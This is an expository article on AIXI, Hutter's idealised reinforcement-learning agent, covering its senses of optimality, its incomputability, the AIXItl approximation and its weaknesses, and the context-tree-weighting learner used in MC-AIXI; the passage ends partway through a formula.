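# Computable approximations to AIXI and the limits of their optimality

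## What is AIXI, and in what senses is it optimal?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment, learns about it from experience, and chooses actions to maximize its expected reward. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining two older theories: sequential decision theory, a method for acting well in an environment whose rules are known, and Solomonoff induction, a method for predicting a sequence whose rule is unknown. No program can compute AIXI, so *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) treats it as a definition of optimal behaviour when computing power is no obstacle, and as a guide for designing agents that can run.

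"Optimal" has at least half a dozen senses in the literature on AIXI, and AIXI is optimal in only some of them.

### The agent and its environment

The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In each cycle, the agent performs an action and then receives a percept from the environment, consisting of an observation and a reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets sent over a network, whose observations come from cameras and other sensors, and whose reward might come from a human supervisor. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. Mathematically, the agent is its policy, a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history.

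An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next percept from the history and the latest action. The only restriction is that an action cannot alter earlier percepts, so an environment may have hidden parts, change its behaviour after a million cycles, and contain inescapable traps. Most work on reinforcement learning makes stronger assumptions, typically that the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), where the latest observation contains everything that matters for the future.

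The value of a policy in a given environment is the total reward an agent can expect from the current history onwards if it follows that policy. Over an endless future this sum may be infinite, so the definition has to limit it. AIXI's formula uses a horizon, counting only the rewards from the next $m$ cycles. Most of the theorems use discounting instead, which gives later rewards smaller weights. A discounting agent still has an effective horizon, the number of cycles that account for all but a small fraction of the total weight. If each cycle counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, the next 459 cycles account for 99% of the weight. Theorists then divide the discounted sum by the total remaining weight, because otherwise every policy's value would shrink to zero over time and any claim about the long run would hold trivially.

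### From a mixture to a plan

If the agent knows its environment, it can find the best plan with expectimax, a calculation that works backwards from the horizon. For every history that could arise by the last cycle, expectimax selects the action with the highest expected reward. It then averages the resulting expected rewards over the percepts that could have led there, weighted by their probabilities, and uses the averages to choose the action one cycle earlier. This repeats until the calculation reaches the present. The order matters because each later choice may depend on the percepts that come before it.

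An agent that does not know its environment needs something to run this calculation on. The Bayesian answer begins with an environment class $\mathcal{M}$, the set of environments the agent considers possible, and a prior weight $w(\nu) > 0$ for each environment $\nu$ in it. The weights sum to 1 and express degrees of belief. Their weighted average is the mixture:

$$\xi(e_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\, \nu(e_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n})$$

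Here $a_{1:n}$ stands for the first $n$ actions and $e_{1:n}$ for the percepts that follow them. As percepts arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that its environment gave to those percepts, then rescales the weights to sum to 1, which gives the posterior. Veness and colleagues prove that the mixture $\xi$ itself satisfies the definition of an environment, so expectimax can run on $\xi$ exactly as it would on a known environment. The resulting policy is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no policy has a higher expected reward under the agent's own mixture.

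A two-lever example shows how expectimax can lead an agent to explore. The steady lever always gives a reward of 1/2. The doubtful lever gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent assigns the good case a prior weight of 0.3. With a horizon of one cycle, the agent should pull the steady lever, since 0.5 is more than 0.3. With a horizon of three cycles, the steady lever yields 1.5 in total. Pulling the doubtful lever first yields a total of 3 with probability 0.3. With probability 0.7, the first pull yields 0 and the agent switches to the steady lever for the other two cycles, for a total of 1. The expected total is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6, so the agent tries the doubtful lever first. It does this without a curiosity bonus, because expectimax takes into account that the agent will choose its later actions after seeing the result.

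In general, if the good case has prior weight $w$, the experiment is worth running when the horizon exceeds $(1-w)/w$ cycles. A more pessimistic agent with $w = 0.1$ needs a horizon of at least ten cycles.

### The AIXI formula

AIXI is this construction with the largest class of environments that programs can describe. In the form that Veness and colleagues give, with the indices set so that the plan spans exactly $m$ cycles, the action at cycle $t$ is

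$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_{t+m-1}} \sum_{o_{t+m-1} r_{t+m-1}} \big[r_t + \cdots + r_{t+m-1}\big] \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_{t+m-1}) \,=\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_{t+m-1} r_{t+m-1}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of program $q$ in bits. A program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts, so each program is a candidate environment.

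The last sum, over programs, is the learning part. It includes every program that would have printed exactly the percepts received so far and would go on to print a particular imagined future. Bayes' rule does not appear as a separate step because a program that gets one percept wrong drops out for good, and the remaining programs keep their weights. Rescaling those weights would multiply the value of every option by the same number, so it would not change which action is best. The alternating maxima and sums to the left are the planning part, which uses the expectimax calculation described above to maximise the reward total in square brackets.

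The weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the simplicity prior, which halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. It equals the probability that fair coin flips fed to the machine would spell out that program, which is 1 in 1,024 for a program of ten bits. In his lecture slides *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter traces the prior to Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations and to Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. He illustrates the problem with the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. The rule "count upwards" continues it with 5, but the polynomial $i^4 - 10i^3 + 35i^2 - 49i + 24$ fits the same four numbers and continues with 29. The prior keeps both rules but gives the polynomial less initial weight because it takes more bits to write down.

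Veness and colleagues report that the formula, although its programs print fixed answers, is equivalent to a mixture over a class that includes every computable probabilistic environment. Each environment $\rho$ has weight $2^{-K(\rho)}$, where $K(\rho)$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that describes $\rho$.

This breadth makes the agent general. A learner built for board games can fail at other tasks because its class of environments contains only board games. AIXI gives positive weight to any environment that a program could simulate with the help of random numbers. Leike argues that this covers most if not all problems in artificial intelligence, and probably the physical universe, since current physical theories are computable. It is still an assumption that the true environment belongs to this class. The framework also places the agent outside the environment,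 connected only by actions and percepts, which suits a chess program better than a robot whose computer is part of the world it acts on.

A theorem about prediction supports AIXI's claim to generality. Veness and colleagues show that, for any computable environment $\mu$ and any sequence of actions, the expected squared errors of AIXI's mixture, summed over all percepts and cycles, never exceed $K(\mu)\ln 2$. For an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 693, so the errors must eventually become negligible. However, the bound applies only to predictions along the actions the agent takes. Most of the problems with AIXI's optimality arise because the bound doesn't cover actions the agent never tries.

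### Optimality relative to the prior

AIXI is Bayes-optimal by construction. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines it as the optimal policy in the mixture. Bayes-optimality means that no policy has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior, not that AIXI does best in the true environment. A different choice of universal Turing machine $U$ gives a different prior and a different optimal policy, and some choices produce an agent that behaves very badly.

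Hutter tried to find a guarantee that depends less on the prior weights. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves that every Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal: no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and strictly better in one. A policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments, so a policy that was never worse and somewhere better would have a higher mixture value than the Bayes-optimal policy, which is impossible by definition. Leike later showed that in the class of all computable environments every policy is Pareto optimal, including foolish ones, which removes most of the result's interest for AIXI. Hutter's stricter version, balanced Pareto optimality, weighs gains in some environments against losses in others. But it uses the prior weights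 to do so, and Leike shows that it amounts to having the highest mixture value at the start, so this guarantee still depends on the prior.

### Optimality in the true environment

The remaining notions compare the agent with an ideal policy that knows the true environment from the beginning. Hutter calls a policy self-optimising if its average reward per cycle approaches that ideal, as the agent's lifespan grows, in every environment of the class. His main theorem is that a Bayes-optimal policy has this property whenever any policy at all has it. Write $V^*_\nu$ for the best achievable value in $\nu$, $V^\xi_\nu$ for the value of the Bayes-optimal policy there, and $V^{\tilde p}_\nu$ for that of a self-optimising rival. Then

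$$w(\nu)\,\big(V^*_\nu - V^\xi_\nu\big) \;\le\; \sum_{\nu' \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu')\,\big(V^*_{\nu'} - V^\xi_{\nu'}\big) \;\le\; \sum_{\nu' \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu')\,\big(V^*_{\nu'} - V^{\tilde p}_{\nu'}\big)$$

The left-hand inequality holds because no term in the sum is negative, and the right-hand one holds because no policy has a higher value on the mixture than the Bayes-optimal policy. The last expression goes to zero when divided by the lifespan, so the first does too. Since $w(\nu)$ is fixed, the loss per cycle in $\nu$ also goes to zero.

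The levers satisfy the theorem's condition because an agent can test the doubtful lever once and then stay with the better one. The pessimistic agent with prior weight 0.1 does this if its lifespan is ten cycles or more, losing at most 1/2 in total reward. If its horizon instead always covers just the next five cycles, however long it has lived, it never tries the doubtful lever and so never observes anything that contradicts its beliefs. The agent remains Bayes-optimal at every step, but if that lever in fact gives a reward of 1, it receives half the reward it could, forever.

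Some classes of environments have no self-optimising policy. Hutter's slides refer to an example called Heaven and Hell, which one can set up with two environments. In the first, going left in the first cycle brings reward 1 for ever and going right brings 0 for ever. In the second, the rewards are swapped, so no policy is optimal in both. A Bayes-optimal agent chooses the direction its prior favours and may receive 0 for ever as a result.

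Asymptotic optimality avoids this difficulty by measuring from where the agent stands now. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two grades of it. Let $h_t$ be the history before cycle $t$ that policy $\pi$ has produced in the true environment $\mu$. The policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, for every $\mu$ in the class,

$$V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

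and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over cycles 1 to $n$ goes to zero as $n$ grows. (In environments with chance in them, the convergence has to happen with probability 1.) Strong implies weak. An agent that meets only the weak condition may go on making serious mistakes for ever, provided that they take up a vanishing share of its time.

A variant of the lever example shows why weak asymptotic optimality can be an acceptable goal. The doubtful lever now gives a reward of 0 at first, and may switch permanently to 1 at some unknown cycle or never switch. An agent that stops testing the lever misses any later change. An agent that tests forever on a fixed schedule loses a little value just before each test if the lever never switches, so the gap between its value and the optimal value never settles at zero. Testing at cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on keeps the average gap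 shrinking towards zero, which satisfies the weak condition. An agent can satisfy the strong condition by testing at random, with a probability that falls to zero slowly enough that the tests never end. Leike points out that Lattimore and Hutter's proof against strong asymptotic optimality, for the class of all computable environments, covers only policies that do not randomise. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) later presented a policy that achieves strong asymptotic optimality for agents with a bounded horizon, by exploring more often when the agent expects to learn more. Kim and Lee use a looser version, strong asymptotic $\varepsilon$-optimality, which requires only that the gap eventually stay within a chosen margin $\varepsilon$.

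When optimality is measured from the agent's present position, an agent that has entered hell counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this odd consequence, and *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) makes the same point about an agent caught in a trap. In the two-environment Heaven and Hell case, every policy is strongly asymptotically optimal, but none is self-optimising.

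The term "self-optimising" also has a second use, and Leike thinks it has caused great confusion. In the discounted version of Hutter's theorem, the Bayes-optimal policy approaches the ideal on histories that a different, sufficiently exploratory policy may have produced, so Kim and Lee describe the property as "off-policy asymptotic optimality". A Bayesian agent with this property would act well if another policy had done the exploring, but the property does not guarantee that the agent acts well on the history it produces itself.

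AIXI does have one guarantee on its own history, which Aslanides describes in *AIXIjs*, a website that demonstrates AIXI and its variants. The guarantee is on-policy value convergence, which means that the value AIXI expects from its policy approaches the policy's true value. AIXI is still not asymptotically optimal. For example, the pessimist at the levers perfectly predicts its reward of 1/2 per cycle but never learns that a reward of 1 was available.

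### What an approximation has to choose

The designer of a program modelled on AIXI has to replace both parts of the formula. For learning, the designer must choose which environments to keep in the class and how to weight them. For planning, the designer must choose how to approximate expectimax with limited time and memory. Veness and colleagues wanted a mixture that a computer can update efficiently and that keeps a bias towards simplicity and some of the original mixture's generality. Their agent, MC-AIXI, learns with a form of context tree weighting, an algorithm that averages over many models of the recent past, and plans with a search that samples possible futures.

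The choice of class determines which environments "every environment in the class" covers and which mixture is used to define Bayes-optimality. The choice of planner determines whether the agent is still Bayes-optimal under that mixture.

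## How close can any program come to AIXI?

A computer can't evaluate the AIXI formula as it stands, however long it runs, because the formula's last sum covers every program that reproduces the history. To find those programs, the computer would have to run all the candidates, and some of them never print the next percept. No general method can tell whether a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps will print something later. This is a form of the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

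A computer can still approach the sum from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one that fits. The estimate never falls and eventually gets arbitrarily close to the true sum, but the computer can never determine how much weight is still missing.

### How far AIXI lies beyond ordinary computation

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) works out what this means for the agent's choices. A problem is computable if some program prints the right answer and stops. It is limit computable if some program prints a guess and keeps revising it until it settles on the right answer, even if nothing signals that the last revision has been made. Anyone can interrupt such a program and use its current guess. Harder problems can't be solved even by endless revision and would require a halting oracle, an imaginary device that tells which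 programs halt. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal of the perfect agent must be limit computable, because otherwise it could not guide practical research.

AIXI's predictions meet this standard. Suppose that, of the programs found so far that fit the history, those predicting a reward of 1 have a total weight of 0.020 and those predicting 0 have a total weight of 0.005. The estimated probability of a reward of 1 is 0.8. If a slow program with weight 0.015 later turns out to fit the history and predict 0, the estimate drops to 0.5. The estimate can rise and fall many times, but it converges. With a finite horizon, the value of each action depends on finitely many such estimates, so it converges too.

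Choosing the best action is harder than estimating the values, because two actions may have exactly the same value. Their estimates can then keep overtaking each other forever, so a program that always recommends the action with the higher current estimate may never settle on one. Either action would be optimal, but the program cannot confirm the tie at any stage of the computation. Leike and Hutter prove that ties can put exactly optimal behaviour beyond limit computability in certain specially built environments.

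An ε-optimal policy, whose value is always within a chosen margin ε of the best, avoids this problem. The program can keep its current recommendation until another action's estimate is clearly higher. Since the estimates converge, it eventually stops switching.

An infinite horizon creates a second obstacle. Some programs in AIXI's mixture print percepts for a while and then print nothing more, as if the environment had ended. The older definition of value counts only the rewards in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and another gives 0.01, after which the environment continues forever without further reward. Under the older definition, the second action has the higher value. To apply this definition, an agent has to know which environments never end, and it cannot learn this by running them for any finite time. Leike and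 Hutter construct a universal machine for which even ε-optimal AIXI, under this definition, is not limit computable. They then propose a definition that counts rewards as they arrive, and prove that under it a limit-computable ε-optimal version of AIXI exists on every universal machine.

The table lists a kind of computation that is sufficient in each case.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
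|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | limit computable | computable |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | limit computable with a halting oracle | limit computable |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, counting rewards as they arrive | limit computable with a halting oracle | limit computable |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, counting only endless futures | limit computable with a stronger oracle | limit computable with a halting oracle |

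AIXI is incomputable because its mixture includes programs whose future output nobody can determine. The first row shows that planning is computable without that mixture. If the environment is known and never ends, a program can ignore everything beyond the effective horizon and finish the expectimax calculation, however long that takes.

In general, finding even an ε-optimal policy is undecidable, so no program can always find one and stop. Leike and Hutter build a universal machine for which any policy within 1/9 of optimal would solve the halting problem. The machine's mixture gives a large weight to an environment that presents the agent with a number $n$ and two actions. The first action gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives a reward of 1 if program number $n$ halts, and otherwise the environment ends with no reward. The values of the two actions under the mixture differ by at least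 1/8, so a policy within 1/9 of optimal has to choose the second action exactly when the program halts.

The margin ε can also shrink towards zero over the agent's lifetime, at any computable rate, so the loss in value can vanish. In theory, a program can therefore come as close to AIXI as one likes if it can compute for as long as it needs before each action. A real agent has a deadline, so it must act on an unfinished estimate whose error is unknown. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter already described AIXI's actions as computable in the limit and added that the convergence is too slow for direct practical use.

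### An environment that defeats any given program

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no computable agent is even weakly asymptotically optimal over the class of all deterministic computable environments.

For any program that chooses between two levers, the proof constructs an environment containing a copy of that program. In each cycle, the environment runs the copy on the history so far to compute which lever the agent will pull. That lever gives a reward of 0 and the other gives 1, so the agent receives 0 in every cycle. Because the agent is computable, the environment is computable too, so it belongs to the class.

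Suppose the agent starts with an estimate of 1/2 for each lever, pulls the lever with the higher average reward so far, and pulls the left lever in a tie. It pulls left first and receives 0. The right lever then has the higher estimate, so the agent pulls it and again receives 0. Both averages are now 0, so it returns to the left lever, and so on forever. In every cycle, the other lever would have given a reward of 1. The gap between the optimal value and the agent's value is therefore always 1, whereas weak asymptotic optimality requires the average gap to go to zero.

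A more sophisticated learning rule doesn't help, because the copy inside the environment uses the same rule. The task isn't inherently hard, since a slightly longer program that runs the agent's program and does the opposite would earn 1 in every cycle. But that program has its own adversarial environment, as does every other deterministic program.

Leike and Hutter use a similar environment to prove that exact AIXI is incomputable on every universal machine. If AIXI were computable, some computable environment would compute AIXI's actions and give reward 0 as long as the agent takes them, and reward 1 in every cycle after its first departure. Suppose this environment has prior weight 0.001. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, so the value it expects from following that policy would eventually fall below 0.001. But every percept would be consistent with this environment,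 so the environment's weight would never fall below 0.001, and departing would always be worth at least 0.001. AIXI would therefore depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

The theorem's adversary takes about as many bits to describe as the agent's program, plus a fixed amount, so a simplicity prior gives it very little weight when the agent is complex. It also has to repeat the agent's computation in every cycle, so a class containing only environments that need much less computation than the agent would exclude this particular adversary. The theorem rules out a deterministic program with a guarantee over the whole class. It does not cover incomputable agents, or programs that use random numbers, whose choices a deterministic environment cannot predict.

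### AIXItl: a vote among programs

Hutter's own answer to AIXI's incomputability was to compare an agent only with rivals of limited length and speed. In the 2000 paper, Hutter first considers cutting down the mixture to environment programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions, $|\mathcal{E}|$ possible percepts and a horizon of $h$ cycles, expectimax on this mixture takes time of the order

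$$|\mathcal{A}|^h\,|\mathcal{E}|^h \cdot 2^l \cdot t$$

per cycle. With only two actions, four percepts and a horizon of ten, the first two factors already come to more than a billion. The result would also be disappointing. In chess, Hutter points out, this agent would be sure to beat only players that search by brute force within time $t$, and such players are very poor.

Hutter therefore applied the limits to complete policies, which may use any shortcut. The resulting agent is AIXItl. Its candidates are programs that output an action and a claimed lower bound on their own value in each cycle. This value is the expected reward, under AIXI's full, incomputable mixture, if the program stayed in control up to the horizon. He calls a program a valid approximation if its claimed bound never exceeds this value after any possible history.

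AIXItl works as follows:

1. Before the first cycle, it generates every string of $l_P$ bits and checks whether the string is a proof, in a fixed formal system, that some program is a valid approximation. It keeps the programs for which it finds a proof.
2. It discards the programs that are longer than $l$ bits.
3. It puts a timer on the rest. If a program does not finish within $t$ steps in some cycle, its bound for that cycle is 0 and its action is arbitrary.
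4. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs on the actual history, including actions that other programs chose.
5. It performs the action of the program with the highest bound, receives the next percept, and returns to step 4.

Without the proofs, a program that always printed an enormous number would win every vote. Lower bounds are suitable because a program can compute valid ones by simulating only some of the environments in AIXI's mixture and adding up the rewards they would give. It can leave out the normalising factor, which is the same for every candidate. Rewards cannot be negative, so the environments it has not simulated could only raise the total.

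Hutter's theorem says that AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program that satisfies its three limits: at most $l$ bits long, at most $t$ steps per cycle, and a proof of validity of at most $l_P$ bits. The phrase has a narrow definition. If $w^*(h)$ is AIXItl's bound after history $h$ and $w^p(h)$ is the bound of the other program $p$, then

$$w^*(h) \ge w^p(h) \quad \text{for every history } h.$$

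This follows almost directly from the construction, since AIXItl always selects the highest available bound. The theorem does not establish that AIXItl collects at least as much reward as every such program.

Suppose one program recommends going left with a bound of 0.3 in some cycle, and another recommends going right with a bound of 0.4. AIXItl goes right. If the first program's true value is 0.9 but it could justify only 0.3 in the time available, AIXItl has made the worse choice. Hutter acknowledges this limitation. He doubts that, beyond a certain level of complexity, a program could find good actions without something like a justification for them, but he accepts that it may not be possible to turn the justification into a good numerical bound in a reasonable time. A program may also be valid without a proof of at most $l_P$ bits, or any proof at all.

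Each bound also assumes that its program will stay in control, but AIXItl may switch to a different program in the next cycle. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game halfway through, when the position suits plans the newcomer doesn't share. Replacing a player with a better one between games does no harm, so the problem should be mild in environments that divide into independent episodes.

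Each cycle takes computing time of the order $t \cdot 2^l$, and the proof search beforehand takes time of the order $l_P \cdot 2^{l_P}$. If $l$ is 100 bits, about as much information as 13 characters of text, and each program runs for one microsecond, a single cycle could take 40 million billion years. The proof search takes even longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. With $l_P = 1{,}000$, there are about $10^{301}$ strings to check. Hutter notes that this one-off search would take longer than all the later cycles combined for any reasonable lifetime.

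Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, expects AIXItl's behaviour to converge to AIXI's "in some sense" as all three limits grow, but does not prove it. The optimality result also does not protect AIXItl from Lattimore and Hutter's adversary. Because AIXItl is a deterministic program, some computable environment always gives it a reward of 0. The obvious way to earn reward there is to run AIXItl and do the opposite, but this takes far more than $t$ steps per cycle, which exceeds the limits the theorem sets for rivals.

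### The hash game

*How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*, a forum post, describes a game that may expose the weakness of relying on proved bounds. In each round, the player sees a random-looking 512-bit string and presses one of two buttons, 0 or 1. The player then sees a 256-bit string that produces the first string under SHA-512, a hash function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Pressing button 1 pays a dollar. The strings don't affect the payment, so a sensible player soon learns to press 1 every time.

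According to the post, AIXI would usually press 1 as well. A natural kind of program for this game stores a list of short strings, shows the hash of each one, and rewards the player for pressing 1. Such a program fits the current round only if some short string hashes to the long string shown. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so its mixture reflects that such a string exists, and the current round fits the familiar pattern.

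The programs inside AIXItl have only $t$ steps and there are about $10^{77}$ possible short strings, so until the player has pressed a button, no program can find the right string or prove that it exists. A program could assume that such a string exists, but its bound would then be too high after histories in which the long string is not a hash of anything. It would not be a valid approximation, and AIXItl would exclude it.

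The remaining programs have to base their bounds on environments that treat the current string as arbitrary. Such an environment must single out the present round as an exception, so its description includes the round's number. Other exceptions in the same round then add comparatively little to the description, for example that this time button 0 gives a reward and button 1 does not. Earlier rounds are no evidence against this, since the exception concerns only the present one. The appearance of the short string confirms that the round was normal, but only after the player has chosen, and the next round raises the same doubt about a new string. The post concludes that AIXItl may go on preferring button 0, however often it plays.

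A commenter objected that the link between the two strings is irrelevant to the link between the button and the dollar. The commenter argued that if AIXItl failed here, it would also fail in a game where both strings were pure noise, and that there is no reason to expect that. The author replied by imagining a player with a reliable test for valid hashes. If the current string failed the test, the player would know that the game had changed and would have reason to doubt the old strategy. According to the author, AIXItl treats its inability to prove that a string is valid the same way it would treat proof that the string is invalid.

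The reply explains why past rounds might count for less than they should, but it doesn't establish that AIXItl presses 0. That depends on whether environments that reverse the payment outweigh those that leave it unchanged. Reversing the payment would normally take extra bits, so the failure seems to need an unlucky choice of universal machine. The post's claim is only that the reversed rule might be shorter in some programming languages. Still, the example points to a real difference between AIXI and AIXItl. After a thousand rounds in which the string was a hash, a person would be nearly certain that the next one is too. AIXItl has no way to express confidence in a mathematical fact that it has neither proved nor disproved. Philosophers and computer scientists call this kind of doubt logical uncertainty.

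In the 2003 paper, Hutter discusses the related case of a message encrypted with RSA, a cipher that anyone can break by finding the two prime factors of a very large number. AIXI can learn to decrypt such messages from very little data, because "factor the number, then decrypt" is a short program and its extreme slowness makes no difference to AIXI. AIXItl could do the same only after an impractically long preparation in which it found the factors. In the hash game, a one-off search would not be enough because every round brings a new string. A large enough $t$ would let the programs search for each short string directly, but the game's designer could then switch to longer ones.

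### Agents that others can inspect or copy

The optimality theorem for AIXItl assumes that an agent affects the world only through its actions. This may be false for a program that runs on a physical computer. Suppose a trader will give $100 for an item worth $1, but only to a machine whose code plainly commits it to handing the item over. A machine running a few lines of fixed code would get the deal. AIXItl would not, however long it trained, because its code contains no such commitment and its actions do not rewrite its code. The same problem can arise even if nobody reads the code. A cautious partner might refuse to cooperate with a machine that heats up, because the heat could mean it is computing a way to cheat. AIXItl would heat up because it runs its full set of programs in every cycle.

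In both cases, a program well within the limits on length and time earns more than AIXItl. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares bounds calculated as if swapping programs left the environment unchanged. One possible repair is to let AIXItl's actions specify temporary programs for the machine, with a backup that restores AIXItl afterwards. AIXItl could then win the trade, but the machine would still depend on a backup process outside AIXItl's control. An opponent with a copy of AIXItl and enough computing power can also work out AIXItl's next action in advance, which is all that Lattimore and Hutter's adversary needs.

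Exact AIXI also treats itself as separate from its environment, so more computing power would not remove this kind of failure. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, try to turn such informal objections into theorems. They focus on a variant of AIXI that uses a single universal distribution to predict both its own actions and its percepts.

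### The price of brute force

Even without these objections, AIXItl would be impractical because of its computing time. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) discusses the general problem, measuring intelligence by the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. Genewein and colleagues report that some algorithms approach AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power, but that brute-force versions would need "very rapidly growing compute resources" for only linear gains in intelligence.

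They attach no growth rate to that statement, but AIXItl gives an idea of the scale, since each extra bit of program length doubles the time per cycle. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the world's effective computing power, which accounts for better hardware, more investment and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If all of that growth went into AIXItl with $t$ fixed, its candidate programs could grow by just over three bits a year.

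Genewein and colleagues also observe that adding computing power to a naive search fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess, and that progress has come from more efficient search. They mention MC-AIXI as one of the more sophisticated approximations.

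## How does a practical approximation learn from a restricted class of environments?

A Bayesian agent that keeps a separate weight for every environment in its class has to update every weight after each percept, so a class of a billion environments requires at least a billion operations per cycle. MC-AIXI avoids this by using a class of prediction suffix trees, which predict each bit of experience from a limited number of preceding bits. These trees overlap so much that a computer can update the whole mixture exactly without going through them one by one.

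### Prediction suffix trees

MC-AIXI stores its history as a string of bits. Every action, observation and reward has a code of fixed length, so the agent predicts a percept one bit at a time.

A prediction suffix tree gives the probability that the next bit is 1. The computer starts at the root and reads the history backwards, taking one branch if the latest bit is 1 and the other if it is 0, then branching again on the bit before that, until it reaches a leaf. The leaf holds the probability. Veness and colleagues give an example with three leaves:

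- If the latest bit is 1, the next bit is 1 with probability 0.1.
- If the latest bit is 0 and the one before it is 1, the probability is 0.3.
- If the latest two bits are both 0, the probability is 0.5.

After the string 1110, the tree predicts a 1 with probability 0.3. It needs one bit of memory in some situations and two in others, so such trees are also called variable-order Markov models.

The designer fixes a maximum depth $D$, the largest number of recent bits that any tree in the class may use. The number of cycles this covers depends on how many bits each cycle takes. In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) used a depth of 96 for a small grid world with 4 bits per cycle, which gives the agent 24 cycles of memory. For a version of the video game Pac-Man, they used a depth of 64 with 26 bits per cycle, so the agent's memory covers only about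 two and a half cycles.

### Estimating the probability at a leaf

The agent starts out knowing neither the shape of the right tree nor the probabilities at its leaves. For any given shape, it learns the probabilities by counting. If a leaf has so far received $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) estimate of the probability that the next bit there is 1 is

$$\frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}.$$

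The estimated probability of a 1 starts at 1/2, rises to 3/4 after a single 1, and reaches 0.95 after nine 1s in a row. It never reaches 0 or 1, so it never rules out either bit.

The KT estimate is itself a Bayesian mixture over every probability $\theta$ between 0 and 1, with a prior density proportional to $\theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$, which slightly favours values near 0 and 1. Multiplying the successive estimates gives the probability of a whole string of bits. A 0 followed by a 1 has probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and so does a 1 followed by a 0. Since the order of the bits makes no difference, the computer only has to store two counts for each leaf.

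Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens (1995), in *The Context-Tree Weighting Method*, developed MC-AIXI's learning algorithm for data compression. A predictor's mistakes can be measured in bits, because a file to which it gave probability $p$ compresses to about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. They prove that encoding any string of $n$ bits with the KT estimate takes at most $\frac12\log_2 n + 1$ more bits than encoding it with the best fixed probability, chosen with hindsight. For a 1,000-bit string, the difference is at most about 6 bits.

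### A prior over tree shapes

The prior weight of a tree shape $M$ is $2^{-\Gamma_D(M)}$, where $\Gamma_D(M)$ is the length of a code for the shape. To write the code, the computer visits the nodes from the root downwards and writes 1 for each node that splits and 0 for each leaf, except at depth $D$, where nodes can't split and it writes nothing. With $D = 3$, the three-leaf example has the code 10100 and a prior weight of 1/32.

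The same prior results from growing a tree at random, with a fair coin flip at each node deciding whether to stop or split, and every branch stopping at depth $D$ if it gets that far. The weights therefore sum to 1. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) treats this code length as an approximation to Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute. The code length measures simplicity only among trees and doesn't account for how short a program could generate the tree.

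A large maximum depth $D$ reduces accuracy only slightly, though it increases computing time. The three-leaf shape takes 3 bits to encode if $D = 2$ and 5 bits for every larger $D$. Willems and colleagues calculate that if all shapes had equal weight, each would take about 150 bits at $D = 8$, including the shape with no splits, which takes 1 bit under the simplicity prior.

### Summing over the whole class

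There are 2 possible shapes at depth 1, 5 at depth 2, 26 at depth 3 and 677 at depth 4. Each further level squares the number and adds one. At depth 32, the smallest depth that Veness and colleagues used in their 2010 experiments, the number of shapes has about 760 million digits.

Context tree weighting (CTW) sums over all of them with one data structure, a full binary tree of depth $D$. Each node $n$ stands for a context, meaning a particular run of most recent bits, and stores how many zeros and ones have followed that context. Write $\mathrm{KT}(n)$ for the KT probability of all the bits counted at $n$, and $n0$ and $n1$ for the two nodes below it. The algorithm gives each node a weighted probability:

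$$P_w(n) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{KT}(n) & \text{if } n \text{ is at depth } D,\\[4pt] \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KT}(n) + \tfrac12\,P_w(n0)\,P_w(n1) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

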